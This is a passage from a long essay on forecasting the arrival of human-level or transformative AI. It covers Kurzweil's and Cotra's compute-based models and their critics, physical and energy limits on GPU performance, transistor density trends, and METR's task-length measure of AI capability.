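In 1999, Kurzweil, an inventor and author, estimated the brain's speed at around 10¹⁶ operations a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Erdil (2025) recounts in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that Kurzweil combined this estimate with Moore's law to predict human-level AI in 2029. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, quotes more detailed figures that Kurzweil gave in 2001. Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to reach 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second in 2023 and ten billion times that speed in 2049. He expected a computer with the 2049 speed to cost one cent by 2059.

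Kurzweil expected growth in price-performance to speed up, and these figures imply a rate of about 2.4x a year from 2023 to 2049 and 3.2x a year in the decade after that. Measured growth has been between 1.3x and 1.5x a year, and the RTX 5090 is about 190 times too slow for his 2023 milestone. Using less precise number formats narrows the gap but doesn't close it. At 1.5x a year, a $1,000 computer would reach his figure around 2038, about fifteen years later than he predicted.

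The hardware-limits view is right about this forecast, because Kurzweil projected accelerating growth and growth slowed. Yet his date of 2029 is closer to what many experts now expect than Cotra's later, more careful estimate. AI developers could buy tens of thousands of chips and improve their algorithms rather than fit their models into a $1,000 computer, so if human-level AI does arrive in 2029, it will be poor evidence for Kurzweil's hardware trend.

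### Cotra's model, step by step

Cotra wrote her 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research. TAI stands for transformative AI, which she defined as a model whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Moravec and Kurzweil had asked how fast a computer must run to match a brain, while Cotra asked how much compute it would take to train a transformative model and when a developer could afford it.

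She began with the training compute needed using the methods of 2020. Nobody knew the figure, so she used six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight. Epoch AI's summary lists these values:

| Anchor | What the training is compared with | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized neural network, feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
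| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, feedback within about 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the activity of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that every anchor is too low. The horizon is the amount of experience a model needs before it can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. In predicting the next word, it finds out at once. In running a company, it might take years. For the three brain-sized networks and the genome anchor, the calculation is

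training compute = compute per second of experience × horizon in seconds × number of training examples

so a horizon a thousand times longer makes training a thousand times more expensive. Cotra considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty.

Next she forecast what developers could afford. She assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years, so that a dollar would buy 1.32 times as much compute each year, and that the price would level off after a millionfold improvement. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute required roughly every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years until it reached 1 percent of the largest economy's output.

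By her original figures, a dollar in 2050 would buy about 4 × 10²⁰ operations and spending would have reached its limit of about $500 billion, so a developer could afford 2 × 10³² FLOP. Better algorithms would have cut the medium-horizon requirement by a factor of a thousand, the most she allowed, to 3 × 10³¹ FLOP. The developer could afford that run and the median runs for the lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors, but not the long-horizon or evolution runs. The affordable anchors carry 60 percent of the weight, but each covers a wide range of requirements, and the full calculation gives a 47 percent chance that transformative AI is affordable by 2050.

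Scott Alexander's essay *Biological Anchors* (2022) gives Ajeya Cotra's overall forecast for transformative AI as a 10 percent chance by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. She rounded her median to 2050, then moved it to 2040 in August 2022, mainly because she had come to think that an AI able to automate AI research would count as transformative.

Cotra also corrected the price of compute at that point. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) lists the reasons. Cotra had based the price on Nvidia's V100, but its successor was two to three times as powerful. Large companies paid a third to a half of the rental price she had used, and developers were getting about half of a chip's peak speed instead of a third. Together these changes made compute nearly ten times cheaper than in her 2020 model. The error was large, but it concerned hardware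 at the time, and she left the growth rate unchanged.

| Forecast | Requirement | Hardware growth assumed | Date | Hardware so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ operations a second | 1.6x a year | $10 million machine before 2010, $1,000 machine by 2030 | Both early |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ operations a second | 1.6x to 2x | $1,000 machine in the 2020s | Reached in 2025 |
| Kurzweil, 1999–2001 | 1–2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second | 2.4x, then faster | $1,000 machine in 2023, human-level AI in 2029 | About 190 times short in 2025 |
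| Cotra, 2020 | 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP for training | 1.32x | 2050 | Growth of 1.3x to 1.5x, from a price nearly ten times lower |

### Hardware as a single number

Cotra's model used a probability distribution more than 20 orders of magnitude wide for the compute requirement, but only one assumed path each for hardware prices, algorithms and spending. Matthew Barnett objected to this in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022). If the price of compute might halve every two years or every four, that uncertainty should widen the final range of dates, but the model left it out. The range around the 2052 median therefore didn't reflect Cotra's full uncertainty, though Barnett noted that she tested other values separately and made only modest claims for the result.

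Barnett also thought her hardware rate was too optimistic. One analysis had found that the price of compute halved about every 3.5 years over the previous decade, and he gave an 80 percent chance that the hardware milestones in her model would come late. At his slower rate, a dollar in 2050 would buy about a seventh as much compute as at hers. By then, spending has reached its limit in the model, and algorithmic progress has reached its limit for most of the anchors that need less compute. Hardware is almost the only thing still improving, so making up the shortfall would take nearly nine years.

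That is much longer than the hardware delays calculated so far, and it explains why hardware can matter so much in a forecast for the 2050s. When everything else has stopped growing, any error in the hardware trend directly shifts the forecast date. Farmer and Lafond's hindcast formula, applied to a fairly steady technology, gave a range of a factor of 36 either way over 20 years. At that stage of Cotra's model, a factor of 36 would shift the date by more than eleven years in either direction.

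A commenter from the chip industry also noted on Barnett's post that the cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. TSMC's Fab 18 cost $17 billion and opened in 2020. If both trends continued, one factory would cost the whole world's yearly output by around 2080. Another commenter replied that newer factories also produce more, so the cost per chip need not rise. But a chipmaker still has to pay for a whole factory, and Cotra's model needs its price trend to last about 50 years.

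Barnett concluded that a corrected forecast would be both wider and later. The wider range is hard to dispute, but it also makes early dates more likely, as another reader pointed out to him, and the early side of the range turned out to matter more.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament whose participants included 80 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events over shorter periods. The superforecasters expected the price of compute to halve only every 4.1 years and spending on the largest training run to double every 8.4 years. Some of their reasons match the hardware-limits view: slower price declines since 2010, physical limits, scarce materials and a possible war over Taiwan. When Hadshar put their median answers into Cotra's model, the model's date moved from 2050 to about 2090.

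By July 2023 compute already cost less than the bottom of the superforecasters' 90 percent range for the end of 2024, and the largest training run had cost more than their median forecast of $35 million. Part of the price error came from the question, which asked about retail prices instead of what large companies pay. Some forecasters also used old data and predicted future prices higher than those already on offer. The superforecasters' long-run rates could still prove right, but so far Cotra's simpler extrapolation has done better than forecasts that gave more weight to the obstacles.

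### The input that was most wrong

In February 2026, Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* revisited the model, using John Crox's 2025 comparison of it with Epoch AI's measurements of what had happened since 2020. Cotra had been close on spending and on how fast compute got cheaper, but she expected algorithms to improve by about 30 percent a year, and they improved by about 200 percent. Alexander writes that effective compute grew 10.7x a year overall, compared with 3.6x in the model.

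Cotra had warned readers that she had spent the least time on algorithms. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 program had fallen 44-fold by 2019, halving every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers find it easier to improve on a narrow, well-defined task. Later research suggested instead that progress is slow on easy tasks, where researchers have already found the simple improvements, and up to ten times faster on hard ones.

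She was also worried about her hardware price forecasts, which she called the part of the report most likely to be "knowably mistaken". She hadn't read the detailed roadmaps that chip engineers publish or interviewed any hardware experts. Reading the roadmaps might not have helped, given how poorly the 2001 roadmap predicted clock speed.

A simple calculation shows how much each error matters. Alexander describes the gap between the models of 2020 and AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude of effective compute. At a constant rate of growth, the gap closes as follows:

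| Assumption | Yearly growth | Gap closes |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates, as Alexander gives them | 3.6x | 2042 |
| Measured rates | 10.7x | 2032 |
| Measured rates, but no hardware improvement | 7.1x | 2034 |
| Measured rates, but algorithms at Cotra's 1.3x | 4.6x | 2038 |

Using Cotra's rate for algorithms delays the date by about six years. Removing all hardware improvement, a much larger change than correcting any error in her hardware rate, delays it by about two years. The table's dates are too early as forecasts because spending can't keep growing at its recent pace. Her own date was later than 2042 partly because she expected growth to slow after 2025, to roughly 2.5x a year by her figures.

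In 2023, Tom Davidson built a later version of the model that included AI speeding up AI research. It originally gave 2043, but the date moved to 2030 when Crox put in the measured growth rates. Alexander points out that 2030 matches what people in the field now expect, but those people have seen the same data, so their agreement doesn't confirm the model. The measured rates are better evidence, and they indicate that most of the error was in the assumed rate of algorithmic progress.

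In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed and that the model was overconfident because it used fixed values instead of distributions. If Cotra had used distributions for all three inputs, the model would have put the chance of transformative AI before 2030 higher than 8 percent. Barnett's objection was therefore sound, although the most important uncertainty was in algorithms, not the hardware he singled out.

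### Yudkowsky's objection to brain comparisons

Yudkowsky thought that better inputs could not fix the method. In his 2021 essay, he argues that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at that level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first, but they have no good measure of the second and know almost nothing about the third.

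Yudkowsky argues that the brain doesn't show how much computation AGI would need, because it uses computation so differently from a machine. The brain also runs on about 20 watts, and nobody concludes that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. People see that this comparison is absurd because they know roughly how brains and chips use energy. They know much less about how either would use computation to think, and Yudkowsky believes that only this ignorance makes the comparison of computing power look reasonable.

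Yudkowsky also argued that estimates of the computation needed, if based on today's methods, will usually be too high, because researchers look for ways to get results with less computation and what they learn accumulates. In 2006, someone working from evolution had put the requirement at about 10⁴³ operations, which Yudkowsky dismissed at the time as absurdly large. He was also suspicious that Cotra's median was 30 years ahead, because an old joke by the writer Charles Platt says that AI is always forecast to be 30 years away. When several inputs are loosely supported, a forecaster can unintentionally arrive at a date that sounds reasonable.

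Cotra's model allowed for better algorithms, but Yudkowsky argued that it assumed too slow a rate of improvement. In her model, better algorithms halve the compute required every two to three years. At that rate, researchers using the methods of 2006 could have matched the AI of 2021 with about 50 times as much compute. Yudkowsky thought this plainly false, and later measurements of algorithmic progress support his view that her rate was too slow.

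Yudkowsky's objection to the method has less support. He expected AGI to come from an approach that Cotra's calculation didn't describe, at least if it took until the 2040s. Alexander finds that no such approach had appeared by early 2026 and that progress had mostly followed measurable trends in effective compute. Alexander also says the very high and very low anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the date. He admits this could be luck.

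Another defence treats the brain as an upper limit on the compute needed. Training one enormous model is a brute-force approach, so Epoch AI suggests reading Cotra's date as a soft limit on how late transformative AI might come, since methods that need less compute could get there sooner. Erdil similarly estimates that 10¹⁵ operations a second to run a model and 10²⁴ FLOP to train it should be enough for any mental task a person can do, given a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. By March 2025, developers had passed both figures and had enough training data for most tasks, but they lacked such an algorithm.

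Erdil then estimated the chance that developers would find it by 2030. He assumed that the search could take up to 10⁴⁵ FLOP, with every order of magnitude above what developers had already used equally likely. He expected their total to grow about a thousandfold by 2030, which would cover three of the fifteen or more remaining orders of magnitude and give about a 20 percent chance. He halved this to allow for errors in the model, then argued that the true figure should be significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute. The estimate depends almost entirely on the even spread across orders of magnitude, which is a guess.

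Other forecasters use measurements of AI systems instead of estimates based on the brain. Epoch AI's Direct Approach uses scaling laws to bound the compute a transformative model would need, and lets users adjust hardware, algorithms and investment separately. This answers Yudkowsky's objection to relying on biology but not his broader one. Forecasters still have to decide what level of performance counts as human, which scaling laws don't determine.

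His objection would be just as strong if engineers knew the speed and price of every chip until 2060. How much it matters depends on how fast effective compute is growing:

| What is growing | Yearly growth | Delay if the requirement is 10 times higher | Delay if it is 100,000 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware, algorithms and spending at recent rates | 10x | 1 year | 5 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | 4x | 1.7 years | 8 years |
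| All three, at Cotra's rates after 2025 | 2.5x | 2.5 years | 13 years |
| Hardware only | 1.5x | 5.7 years | 28 years |

A factor of 100,000 is small compared with the spread in Cotra's anchors, whose medians run from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP. Crossing that range takes 13 years if compute grows 10x a year and about 74 years at 1.5x. Moravec and Kurzweil relied on hardware alone, so their dates were very sensitive to their estimates of the brain's computing power. Recent growth makes forecasts much less sensitive to such estimates, but only while it lasts. If human-level AI needs far more compute than expected, much of the additional growth will have to come after spending has levelled off.

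### Current dates and slow adoption

Most current estimates are earlier than Cotra's. In February 2026 Alexander put the range of serious opinion at the late 2020s to the 2040s, with later dates coming mainly from people who expect present methods to fail. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its dates slightly earlier in its mid-2026 update and reported feeling somewhat more confident in them. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has long put the chance of AGI by 2028 at roughly 50 percent.

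Legg's forecast has hardly changed in 25 years. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) records that in about 2000, he and Kurzweil were both predicting AGI in the late 2020s. If he is right, his will be one of the few long-range AI forecasts to succeed, though one success among many published dates wouldn't show that the method works.

These dates refer to different events. Legg means a system that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can. Cotra's transformative AI has to change the world, but her model calculates only when someone could afford to train it. A forecast can depend heavily on which event is chosen. According to Hadshar, the superforecasters gave a 13 percent chance of AGI by 2070 but less than 4 percent for transformative AI, which the question defined as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15 percent. Most of them evidently thought AI could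 match people at work without producing that much growth.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a related view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet, and they distinguish between inventing a new method, building products with it, and the spread of those products through the economy. Products can spread only as fast as people and organisations change how they work, so they expect the effects of AI to arrive well after the abilities that make them possible.

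Past technologies give some idea of the delay. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander notes that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. AI has so far spread faster than the PC did in nearly every way, and he suggests ten years as a simple middle estimate. The delay could be shorter because AI, unlike any earlier technology, can help organisations adopt it. But an organisation still has to decide how far to trust it and who is responsible when it fails.

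If adoption does take about ten years, the date of AI's main economic effects depends more on organisations than on chips. Shortening adoption to five years would bring those effects forward by five years, while a complete halt in hardware progress would delay them by two years at recent rates of growth. Forecasters also have only a few years of data on the adoption of AI at work, compared with decades of data on hardware prices.

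## A 2022 forecast that GPU performance will stop rising

Cotra's model assumed that chips would stop improving after a millionfold gain in price-performance. In 2022, researchers at Epoch AI tried to calculate a ceiling from the size of atoms. *Predicting GPU Performance* forecasts that GPUs will stop getting faster between 2027 and 2035, because transistors will be too small to shrink any further. A forecaster who accepts this forecast cannot extend the hardware trend for current kinds of chips through the 2030s.

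### Running two trends into two limits

The researchers collected data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and looked for features that explained how many operations a second each could do. They began with 21 candidates, including clock speed and memory size, and kept two: transistor size and the number of cores. Together these explain 95 percent of the variation in performance, measured on a logarithmic scale. Their fitted formula is

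log₁₀(operations per second) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.40 × log₁₀(transistor size in nanometres)

Doubling the number of cores in a GPU raises its performance by 89 percent, and halving the transistor size raises it by 32 percent. The number of cores had been doubling every 2.7 years and transistor size halving every 4.8 years, which together give performance growth of about 34 percent a year. Most of that growth comes from adding cores, but chipmakers could add them largely because transistors were shrinking.

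In the model, transistors keep shrinking at their past rate until they reach a limit. Nobody knows the exact limit, so the researchers drew it at random from a range with a minimum of about 0.7 nanometres, slightly more than the width of a silicon atom, and a median of 1.5. Once transistors stop shrinking, designers can still fit more cores on a chip by building each core from fewer transistors. The simplest cores in the data had about 600,000 transistors, and the model assumes designers can't go much below that. When they reach this second limit, performance stops rising.

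The researchers ran the simulation 1,000 times. For the fastest GPUs, the median date was 2030 for the limit on transistor size and 2033 for the limit on cores. Performance levelled off at between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion operations a second. This range is for 32-bit arithmetic, which uses 32 ones and zeros for each number, and excludes the special units that GPUs have for AI.

The same method predicted a higher plateau for typical GPUs than for the fastest ones, at up to 5,000 trillion operations a second. That can't be right, since the same physics limits both and a typical GPU can't be faster than the fastest one. Epoch AI attributes the discrepancy to faster past growth among typical GPUs and trusts the forecast for the fastest GPUs more. The predicted ceiling therefore depends on how the researchers fitted the trends as well as on physical limits.

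### The chips of 2026

The plateau was forecast for 2027 at the earliest, but the newest data-centre GPUs already show what the forecast missed. The table compares Nvidia's H100, released in September 2022, with two chips from 2026. The H100's figures come from Epoch AI's hardware data, and those for the 2026 chips come from their manufacturers, Nvidia and AMD.

| Trillions of operations a second | H100 (2022) | Nvidia Rubin (2026) | AMD MI455X (2026) |
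|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, ordinary units | 67 | 130 | 315 |
| 16-bit, matrix units | 990 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| 4-bit, matrix units | Not supported | 35,000 | 40,300 |

In 32-bit arithmetic, both new chips fall within the predicted plateau. This only weakly supports the forecast, because the predicted range spans a factor of ten and AMD's MI300X had already entered it in 2023. The growth rates are also inconclusive. Nvidia's 32-bit performance rose 1.9-fold in about four years, less than the 2.8-fold expected from the model's trend for the fastest GPUs. AMD's rose 6.6-fold between its MI250X of November 2021 and the MI455X, more than the 3.4-fold expected from the trend.

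AI developers, however, do most of their arithmetic in shorter formats. In 16-bit arithmetic the H100 had reached the top of the predicted plateau in the year of the forecast. In 4-bit arithmetic the new chips are 35 to 40 times above it. (Nvidia also advertises 50,000 trillion for Rubin, but that figure assumes that the chip can skip some of the zeros in a calculation.)

Multiplying shorter numbers is faster because multiplication combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other. Two 4-bit numbers need 4 × 4 = 16 combinations and two 16-bit numbers need 256, so a 4-bit multiplier takes roughly a sixteenth of the circuitry of a 16-bit one. Shorter numbers also take less memory. They are much less precise, since a 4-bit number can have at most 16 values, but neural networks still work with a good deal of rounding.

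Matrix units also save circuitry, because each one multiplies whole blocks of numbers with a single instruction, which lets many multipliers share the same control circuits.

### Where the gains since 2022 came from

Between the H100 and Rubin, peak performance in the fastest format suited to AI rose 35-fold, from 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second to 35,000 trillion 4-bit ones. The figures in the table split this into three factors:

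| Source | Gain | Share of the growth (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 32-bit performance | 1.9x | 19% |
| Further gain in the matrix units | 2.1x | 21% |
| Shorter numbers, from 16 bits to 4 | 8.8x | 61% |
| Total | 35x | 100% |

(The shares add up to 101 because of rounding.) The model covered only ordinary 32-bit performance, so it left out the sources of about four fifths of the growth.

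A larger package accounts for the remaining fifth. The H100 is a single 814-square-millimetre piece of silicon. Rubin joins two pieces, each about as large as chip-printing machines can make, according to WhatPSU's *NVIDIA Unveils Next-Generation "Rubin" GPU*. Rubin has twice the silicon and 1.9 times the ordinary 32-bit performance, so it does no more of this arithmetic per square millimetre than the H100.

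Epoch AI considered larger chips but expected little gain from them, because by Pollack's rule a chip with ten times the area would be only about three times as fast. That rule describes what happens when designers make a single core bigger. AI chips instead use extra area for more cores and matrix units, which can work in parallel, so performance can grow almost in proportion to area. But a bigger chip costs more, so buyers may not get more performance per dollar.

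Transistor counts are a fairer measure of what manufacturing contributed. Rubin has 336 billion transistors, according to Jon Peddie Research, 4.2 times as many as the H100. Adding a second piece of silicon roughly doubled the count, and packing transistors more densely roughly doubled it again. Performance in 16-bit arithmetic rose 4.0-fold, almost as much as the transistor count. Denser transistors therefore supplied roughly a factor of 2 out of the total of 35.

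This supports the steady-trend view's claim that AI hardware can improve quickly without much help from smaller transistors. It also identifies a trend break that forecasters can anticipate. Peak performance per GPU has grown about 2.4x a year since 2022, but only 1.4x a year at a fixed 16 bits. Over ten years, the first rate gives about a 7,000-fold gain and the second about 33-fold. Extending the faster rate assumes that chips can keep using shorter numbers, but going from 16 bits to 4 took two halvings, and two more would leave a single bit.

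The gains from shorter numbers also reach AI training slowly. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) suggests that 8-bit training could become standard by around 2028, and 4-bit training perhaps later. Training can become unstable at 4 bits. A developer who moves from 16 bits on an H100 to 8 bits on Rubin gets about an 18-fold gain per chip, compared with 35-fold at 4 bits.

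32-bit speed alone can give the false impression that GPU performance has stopped rising. Wccftech reports that AMD's MI355X had the same 32-bit speed as its predecessor, the MI300X, while its 16-bit matrix speed nearly doubled. AMD's next chip then doubled the 32-bit speed as well. If 32-bit performance does level off around 2030, it may be because chipmakers prefer to use their transistors for something else, rather than for the reason the forecast gives.

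### What a limit on size can rule out

A physical limit can improve a forecast because a trend has no ceiling. For example, the range given by Farmer and Lafond's method keeps widening, including at the top, the further ahead it forecasts. A real physical limit rules out every outcome above it, however much money companies spend. But progress may stop long before the limit because of cost or heat, and the limit alone doesn't show when progress will stop. Epoch AI got its dates by extending past trends to the limits, so the dates are no more reliable than those trends.

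A limit also has to apply to the quantity the forecaster is measuring. Epoch AI's data gave each GPU's process node, which an appendix describes as "a made-up term" for something related to transistor size. The researchers defended using it because node names had closely followed the transistor's smallest real dimension in past chips. But that dimension is usually the gate length or fin width, which doesn't determine how many transistors fit on a chip.

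In a 3-nanometre process, the gates are about 48 nanometres apart. The H100 has one transistor for every 10,000 square nanometres of chip area, which is a square 100 nanometres on a side. The 0.7-nanometre floor comes from a 2020 laboratory transistor whose fin was a single atom-thin layer. A fin can hardly get thinner than that, but the spacing between transistors could still shrink much further.

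imec's roadmap shows how little a limit on names means. The names of its A5, A3 and A2 nodes are all below the model's floor, yet the gates in the A3 node are still to be 39 nanometres apart. Because real distances shrink more slowly than names, transistors could contribute less before 2030 than the model assumes and go on contributing after it.

The model also leaves out stacking. According to Jon Peddie Research, AMD's MI455X has eight pieces of silicon that do calculations, bonded to two others that hold memory and connections. Stacking gets around a limit on area, but all the layers still have to get rid of their heat.

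### The energy limit

Limits on energy are harder to avoid. To erase a bit, a computer forces a memory cell that could hold either a 0 or a 1 into one known state. This makes the cell more orderly, and the laws of thermodynamics then require it to release some heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum in 1961:

energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. This minimum is the same for any material, including silicon and carbon nanotubes. A computer could go below it only by not erasing bits, an approach called reversible computing.

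Real chips are nowhere near this limit. Switching a logic gate takes at least 10⁻¹⁶ joules, about 35,000 times the Landauer minimum, by figures that Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) collected in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. (CMOS is the standard design for silicon chips, with paired n-type and p-type transistors.) They estimated how far such chips could still improve in practice, using the formula

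energy per operation = energy per switch × number of switches + wire capacitance × voltage²

A switch needs at least ten times the Landauer minimum, or random heat would flip it too often. The researchers allowed for 10 to 350 times that minimum. They assumed 30 to 3,000 switches for each 4-bit operation, depending on how much control circuitry is involved. A chip also uses energy to charge its wires whenever it sends a signal, and their capacitance per centimetre has barely changed since 2007.

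When every input is set to the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, the switches and the wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation. A transistor that used no energy would therefore only halve the total, and a forecast that considered only new transistor materials would leave out possible energy savings in the wires.

When the researchers simulated many combinations of inputs, the efficiency limit averaged 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. They assumed that a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy, which puts the 16-bit limit at about 207 times the H100's efficiency. They give even odds that improvement will stop before roughly 200-fold, and in their summary they estimate that 50- to 1,000-fold improvement is still possible.

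Nvidia assumes in its own comparisons that each Rubin GPU uses 1,800 watts, while the H100 used 700. Rubin is four times as fast as the H100 at 16 bits, but only 1.6 times as efficient. Efficiency could still improve about 130-fold before reaching the estimated limit. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports a longer trend of 40 percent a year. At that rate, efficiency would improve 29-fold in ten years and more than 800-fold in twenty, which would exceed the limit. On the central estimate, the trend would have to end around 2041.

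*Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, a 2023 talk by Sandia National Laboratories, leaves much less room for improvement. It puts conventional silicon about a factor of ten from its ultimate limits. At 40 percent growth a year, chips would use up that factor in less than seven years. The two estimates may differ partly because Sandia's is for low-level circuits, while Ho and colleagues compare a complete commercial GPU with an ideal chip that wastes far less circuitry on control. By their calculation, the H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it does per clock cycle, while a bare 16-bit multiplier needs around 4,800. Better design could close some of that gap without new physics.

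Energy also limits price-performance. Ho and colleagues estimate that an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and uses about $3,000 of electricity over five years, at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. At that electricity price and their central estimate of the energy-efficiency limit for 16-bit chips, a dollar would buy at most 10²² operations even if the hardware were free. That is about 2,000 times what a dollar buys with an H100 running at full speed. Reaching this ceiling would take 19 to 29 years if price-performance grew 1.3x to 1.5x a year. Cotra's figure for 2050, 4 × 10²⁰ operations per dollar, is well below the ceiling, but she expected prices to level off only after a millionfold improvement, which would be about ten times the ceiling.

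Even a remote limit can rule out a long extrapolation. Ho and colleagues calculate that if chips reached the estimated limit and a developer spent as much energy as the world used in 2021 on one year-long training run, the run would have about ten billion times the compute of GPT-4. At the recent growth rate of 5x a year, training compute would reach that level in 14 years. A forecaster can therefore conclude that this growth rate will fall before the late 2030s without knowing anything about future transistors.

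New kinds of hardware could raise the limit on chip performance. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that chips could improve about a hundredfold within the current paradigm and about a millionfold if they approached Landauer's limit. The 10,000-fold difference depends on inventions whose timing nobody can predict. The hardware-limits view is therefore stronger for forecasts that reach past about 2040 than for those that end in the mid-2030s.

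### A 2021 forecast of denser chips

Epoch AI's researchers cited a more optimistic forecast, which they summarised as transistor density gains of 20- to 100-fold. It comes from *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress* (Veedrac, 2021), a pseudonymous essay on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. Veedrac plotted fifty years of data, covering a 30-million-fold increase, and saw no sign of a slowdown, as transistor density had doubled about every 2.5 years with very little deviation.

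GPUs then had about 50 million transistors per square millimetre. The industry's roadmap implied about a billion by around 2028, a 20-fold gain. Veedrac thought building upwards could bring a further hundredfold gain, but treated this as a rough estimate of what physics allows.

Rubin's two pieces of silicon hold about 200 million transistors per square millimetre, if each is about the size of the H100. That is roughly four times the 2021 figure, which matches doubling every 2.5 years. Density would have to rise another fivefold by 2028 to meet the 20-fold forecast, but imec's figures imply that logic density will rise only about 1.2-fold in that time.

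Even the fourfold gain overstates how fast manufacturing improved. In 2021, Nvidia's GPUs used older 7- and 8-nanometre processes, while the best phone and laptop chips were already a generation ahead, so some of the increase since then came from catching up. Veedrac reviewed the forecast four years later and found that the densest chips on sale were only about 35 percent denser than Apple's M1, the densest in the original plot. The old trend would have tripled density in that time. However, the M1 had been above the trend, and chips had fallen below it before when a major new process was about to arrive. Veedrac therefore concluded that the evidence favoured a slowdown but was still compatible with the old trend continuing.

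The worst shortfall was in static random-access memory (SRAM), the fast memory on the chip beside the circuits that calculate. Each SRAM cell usually uses six transistors to store a 0 or 1 for as long as the power is on. TSMC and Intel both say their newest processes fit about 38 million bits of SRAM into a square millimetre, a gain of just under 20 percent after several years with almost none. Veedrac wrote that the original essay should have recognised how serious this problem would become.

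AI chips need a lot of SRAM because fetching a number from memory outside the chip takes far more time and energy than multiplying it. If SRAM cells stop shrinking, adding on-chip memory requires more silicon, and a newer process makes the chip more expensive without making its memory much smaller. AMD makes the calculating parts of the MI455X on TSMC's 2-nanometre process but puts the large shared memory on separate pieces made on the older 3-nanometre process. This avoids paying the higher 2-nanometre price for circuits that would gain little from the newer process.

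The industry roadmap behind the 2021 forecast had projected that the narrowest wires would reach a half-pitch (half the distance from one wire to the next) of 8 nanometres in 2028, and it now gives 2033. But by the time of the review, the performance of AI chips had risen so fast that Veedrac could no longer tell how much of the increase came from density. The forecast was too optimistic about transistors, but its broader conclusion that hardware would leave AI plenty of room to grow has held so far.

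Veedrac's forecast for memory technology did worse. The 2021 essay listed many possible replacements for DRAM and said it was almost inevitable that one would succeed. Four years later, little more had been heard of most of them, and the industry was mainly stacking more of the DRAM it already had. DRAM had also kept getting denser, roughly doubling each decade, which was more than Veedrac had expected. The review's explanation was that new nanotechnologies usually fail, and that having ten candidates had helped much less than it seemed it should. The gains came from improving the technology already in use, although people on the steady-trend side often cite a long list of candidate technologies as a reason for confidence.

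## The task-length trend and the effect of slower compute growth

Chip forecasts don't show what AI will be able to do. Since 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has published a series that measures this by the length of tasks an AI can complete. Many forecasters now extend the series into the future, as others did with Moore's law. Its trend already seems to have changed once, most likely because developers changed how they train their models rather than because chips changed.

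### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from small everyday steps in programming to projects that take a person more than eight hours. METR timed skilled people on many of the tasks, estimated the time for the rest, and had AI models attempt them. Models succeed at most of the short tasks and few of the long ones, so METR fits a curve to each model's results:

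chance of success = σ(slope × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) equal to one half. The slope sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When a task takes exactly as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel and the chance of success is 50 percent. For example, a model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 1 would succeed at four-hour tasks 20 percent of the time and at 15-minute tasks 80 percent of the time, so its 80 percent horizon is 15 minutes.

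A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person five hours. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the software business, points out that this is not how long an AI can work unattended. The number also depends on which tasks METR chose. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique, describes it as a precise measure of skill at software tasks, tied to one set of 228 tasks.

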